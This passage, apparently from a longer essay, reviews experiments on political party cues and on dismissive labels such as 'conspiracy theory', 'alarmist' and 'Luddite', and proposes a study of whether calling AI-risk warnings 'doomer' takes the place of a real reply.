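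The students also thought they were less easily influenced than other people. In the fourth study, they rated the influence of their party's lawmakers at 3.43 out of 7 on their own opinion, but at 5.24 on other Democrats and 5.61 on Republicans. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a label has swayed them.

Cohen chose students with strong political views, and the first study had only about nine people for each figure in the table. The reports in the first two studies also quoted politicians' arguments, so students may have responded to those as well as to the party names. To check this, Cohen gave another 29 liberals the generous programme with no quotations. Those who read that Democrats opposed it rated it 4.07, against 5.20 for those who read nothing about the parties, so the party's position affected ratings even without the politicians' arguments.

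A party's position is also better evidence than an insult. A liberal student could reasonably assume that Democrats in Congress had read the bill and found something wrong with it. The word "Luddite" gives the hospital board no reason to think anyone has examined the pharmacist's log.

### Why arguments still counted in later experiments

Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, ran two experiments that suggest people follow their party less than Cohen found. He concluded that people rarely know even a little about a policy, but that when they do, what they know affects their attitudes at least as much as their party's position does. Cohen's results may differ partly because each article in that study gave the policy itself only one or two paragraphs.

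In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether an argument is less persuasive when the reader's own party leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, takes the opposite position. Their large survey experiment covered 24 policy issues and used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence.

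Learning the leader's position changed people's attitudes. But it did not make them "ignore or discount arguments and evidence" against that position, Rand said in a statement from MIT Sloan (2023). In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand says people treated the leader's position and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. Brailey and Kelly later repeated the analysis, added further checks and got the same result (*A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*).

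These findings conflict with Cohen's less than they seem to, because Cohen compared the sizes of two influences, while Tappin and his colleagues measured whether one of them weakened the other. Suppose 50% of a party's voters support a policy, a good argument adds 5 percentage points, and their leader's opposition subtracts 15. Support among voters who encounter both is 40%, so the leader's opposition has outweighed the argument. But without the argument, support would have been 35%, so the argument still added 5 points.

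Simple addition does not explain all of Cohen's results. If it did, liberals would have preferred the generous programme by the same margin whichever party supported it. They preferred it by 1.20 points when Republicans were the supporters, but slightly preferred the harsh one when Democrats were. Conservatives also preferred the generous programme when it came from Republicans. Cohen suggests that people may trust a party more when it goes against its usual position. If so, a warning about AI may be more persuasive from someone who builds it than from a lifelong critic of technology. This is the idea behind the "surprising validators" that Bristow and colleagues described.

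According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, while encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. This suggests that the pharmacist would do better to hand round her log than to ask the board to keep an open mind, though the log might still not be enough to win the vote.

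### Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory"

"Conspiracy theory" is more like "alarmist" than a party name is, because people use it to dismiss a claim. Several scholars had assumed that the phrase makes a claim less believable, but nobody had tested this until Wood ran the two experiments reported in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016).

In the first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various claims were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some claims were speculative, while others described things the US government had really done, such as mind-control experiments on its own citizens. One group saw the claims labelled "ideas" and the other saw them labelled "conspiracy theories". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 in both groups. The true ones averaged 3.23 as ideas and 3.34 as conspiracy theories, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

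Participants in the first experiment might already have made up their minds, so Wood invented a scandal for the second. He showed 802 Americans a news article in which Canada's ruling party denied using public money to fund its re-election. The headline referred either to "Corruption Allegations" or to "Conspiracy Theories". On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the allegations averaged 4.89 with the first headline and 4.81 with the second. Given the margin of error, the label may have had no effect, or it may have lowered belief by up to about a quarter of a point.

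Wood's experiment was a mild test because the label appeared in a headline about a foreign country and no opponent was using it to win an argument. Misusing public money is also such an ordinary accusation that readers may have decided it was not really a conspiracy theory. Wood points out that people answered anonymously, whereas in company they might reject a claim for fear of looking like a conspiracy theorist. That fear could affect the pharmacist's colleagues, who vote in front of one another.

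In *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021) repeated the first of Wood's experiments with 170 Americans. They added questions, such as whether other people would take a claim seriously or ridicule someone for believing it. The label made no clear difference to any of the answers.

The label may have had no effect partly because some participants supplied it themselves. At the end, 42 people who had read about "ideas" remembered reading about "conspiracy theories", apparently because they had thought of the label on their own, while only one person made the opposite mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because Douglas and colleagues still found no effect after removing everyone who misremembered. Someone who hears that AI may kill everybody could likewise think "doomer" before an opponent says it.

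The team then tested whether disbelief leads people to use the label. Among 199 British undergraduates, those who believed a claim less were more inclined to call it a conspiracy theory, but the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.22 for two sets of claims), so belief accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the variation in use of the label.

In two further studies, with 150 and 151 Americans, the researchers compared more and less plausible versions of similar claims. For example, one claim was that North Korea had hijacked Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, and the less plausible version was that a black hole had swallowed it. Participants applied the label more readily to the less plausible claims. This supports the idea that people apply the label because they disbelieve a claim, but the versions also differed in other ways. The black hole story may be closer to what people expect of a conspiracy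 theory.

If "doomer" works in the same way, a listener who hears it mainly learns that the speaker does not believe the warning. That is useful if the speaker has studied the question and has a good record, but the listener would learn as much if the speaker simply said they didn't believe it.

A later survey of 1,000 American adults suggested that more contemptuous wording has a larger effect. Each person rated their belief in one of three statements about the Kennedy assassination from 0 to 10. Belief that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone averaged 6.25 when the statement had no label, 6.22 when it called the "conspiracy theory" justified, and 4.78 when it dismissed an "unjustified belief" as "just another conspiracy theory".

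The researchers took this as evidence that the label can reduce belief. But agreeing with the dismissive statement meant rejecting the conspiracy, while agreeing with either of the others meant accepting it. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. If that tendency moved every answer by about three-quarters of a point, it would raise measured belief for the first statement and lower it for the third, which would account for the whole gap of 1.47. The word "unjustified" may also have had its own effect.

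The label "conspiracy theory" may also be unusually weak. Douglas and colleagues cite research suggesting that calling a report "fake news" immediately affects whether people believe it. They add that a label might work slowly, through years of repetition, or be more effective when it comes from someone the audience trusts, and a short experiment with strangers would miss both effects.

### Stereotypes of the messenger

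Wood suggests that the label might harm the reputation of conspiracy theorists without making their theories less believable. Films often show a conspiracy as exciting and the person who uncovers it as unbalanced. Wood's suggestion is relevant to "doomer" and "Luddite" because they label people rather than claims.

The best evidence comes from research on activists. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues examined whether people resist social change partly because they dislike those who campaign for it. They first asked Canadian students and American volunteers what a typical feminist or environmentalist is like. The answers included "militant", "eccentric" and unhygienic, according to Jarrett's *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (2014).

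In one of the five main studies, undergraduates read about a feminist who either took part in rallies or raised money through social events. They then read an article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by her. Students who thought the author was the rally-goer were less inclined to do anything for women's rights themselves. A statistical analysis linked this to their seeing her as militant and eccentric. A second study, in which 140 Americans read about an environmentalist, had similar results and suggested that people also did not want to associate with someone like him.

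These experiments test fairly well whether an author's image can weaken an article. They are less useful for judging the effect of labels, because Bashir and colleagues changed what the activist did as well as how readers saw her, so the second feminist did not go to rallies. The studies also measured what people intended to do, and someone can accept every fact in an article without wanting to join its author.

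Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel note that some stereotypes of activists are positive and that leaders of a movement can benefit from them. Merchant and the student clubs that call themselves Luddite may hope for a similar benefit, but the experiments on adopting an insult suggest that people who adopt one can lose some goodwill.

A campaigner's behaviour can do similar damage without any label. *The Activist's Dilemma* reports six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that blocked roads, vandalised property or took other extreme action. In five of the six, a bad reaction to the protest also reduced support for the cause. "Luddite" might make people think of such protests even when the critic has only written a report. An experiment could test this by describing the same report as the work of "a Luddite" or "a critic of the machine", and asking readers what else they think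 its author has done.

### What people avoid saying

A label could also affect a debate without changing anyone's opinion, by making people keep quiet about a worry they share. Wood mentions earlier research on online comments about the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that few commenters would call their own views a conspiracy theory, even when they believed that the US government had carried out the attacks. They argued back when others used the phrase. The nurse rejected a label in a similar way with "I'm no Luddite, but".

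Douglas and colleagues describe two experiments by Anthony Lantian's team in France, in which some people had to defend conspiracy theories about the 2015 shooting at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and others had to criticise them. Those who defended the theories were more afraid of social exclusion, apparently because they expected others to think badly of them. But the materials used the phrase "conspiracy theories" for both groups, so this greater fear may have come from the opinion itself rather than the label.

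Experts may hold back as well. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They found that several of these scientists' forecasts had been too mild, even though critics had accused the scientists of alarmism for two decades. Satellites measured sea level rising by a little over 3 millimetres a year from 1993, while the central projection of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had been about 2.

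Another of their cases was the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, which could have raised it considerably. The IPCC stated this, but a reader who saw only the numbers could easily miss it.

Their cases also included the ozone layer over the Arctic. In February 1992 scientists working with NASA announced that conditions there could produce an ozone hole within weeks. The air then warmed, no hole formed, and critics accused NASA of scaremongering. A scientist who remembered this would have had good reason to delay the next warning or word it more carefully.

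The paper shows that experts sometimes understate a danger, but not how often fear of a label is the cause. It attributes much of the caution to scientific norms such as restraint and objectivity, which would also affect scientists whom nobody had ever called alarmist. In the case of the ice sheet, nobody in 2007 had a reliable model of how fast the ice would flow, so leaving out the number was not necessarily timid.

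The choice of cases is another problem. The IPCC also overstated a risk in 2007, when one of its reports said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that scientists sometimes overpredict, but thought they underpredict more often. To establish a general bias, researchers would need to list all the forecasts made at a particular time and count the errors in each direction.

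Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI researchers. Several of them gave high estimates of the risk of extinction under their own names in September 2026, so the word "doomer" has not silenced everyone. But public statements can't show how many of their colleagues said nothing, or whether those colleagues were more worried about the label, their employer or being wrong.

Researchers could use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their worry about AI. A random half of a group sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus "AI will probably cause human extinction". Everybody reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the second half agree with the extra statement. If only 25% say so when asked directly and by name, about 15% are probably concealing it. At a company where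 most people are worried, the direct question could instead give the higher figure, because a researcher there might hide her optimism.

### "Alarmist" and "denier" as a pair

People who doubt the danger of climate change call those who warn of it "alarmists" or "warmists", and are called "deniers" in return. Howarth and Sharman (2015), in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, reviewed research on these and similar labels. They argued that the labels push a wide range of opinions into opposing groups and make it harder for people who disagree to have a useful conversation.

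Many opinions fit neither "denier" nor "alarmist". An economist might accept everything the IPCC reports about warming and still think a proposed carbon tax is too high. She denies none of the science and is not raising an alarm, but in a debate with only those two labels, each side may place her on the other side.

It is fair to call someone a "denier" for saying that human activity has not warmed the planet, or an "alarmist" for predicting disasters that did not happen by the dates given. But most people called either name have said nothing so clearly mistaken.

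Howarth and Sharman's argument that labels divide people is plausible, but their paper was a review and could not show whether the labels caused the division or resulted from it. Douglas and colleagues' evidence that disbelief comes before the label is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Cohen's results give some support to the first, since his students changed their views considerably once they knew which side a policy belonged to. But those students had already taken sides, whereas a word such as "doomer" would have to create a side for people who had none. No experiment has shown that such a word can do this.

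### How to test "doomer" itself

An experiment on whether a label takes the place of a reply would need to include a reply for comparison. Participants could read a short warning about AI, based on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and then one of four responses from an opponent. The opponent could say nothing about the warning, call its author a "doomer", explain why the break-in was less serious than it seemed, or use the label and give the explanation. Participants would then say how likely they thought the danger was, whether anyone had answered the warning, and whether they wanted to hear more from its author.

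If readers who saw only the label were about as likely as those who saw only the explanation to say that someone had answered the warning, the label would have taken the place of a reply. If the label didn't change how much they believed the warning but made them not want to hear from the warning's author again, that would support Wood's suggestion about reputations.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Wood needed about 800 people in two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. Four groups of that size, or 1,600 people, would be enough to compare any two responses. Testing whether the label made the explanation less persuasive would take about 3,200 people, because the test compares two differences and so has twice the margin of error of a two-group comparison with the same total number of people. Even in an experiment that large,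 readers would see the label once, from a stranger, while people who follow the AI debate have heard it for years from people they know.
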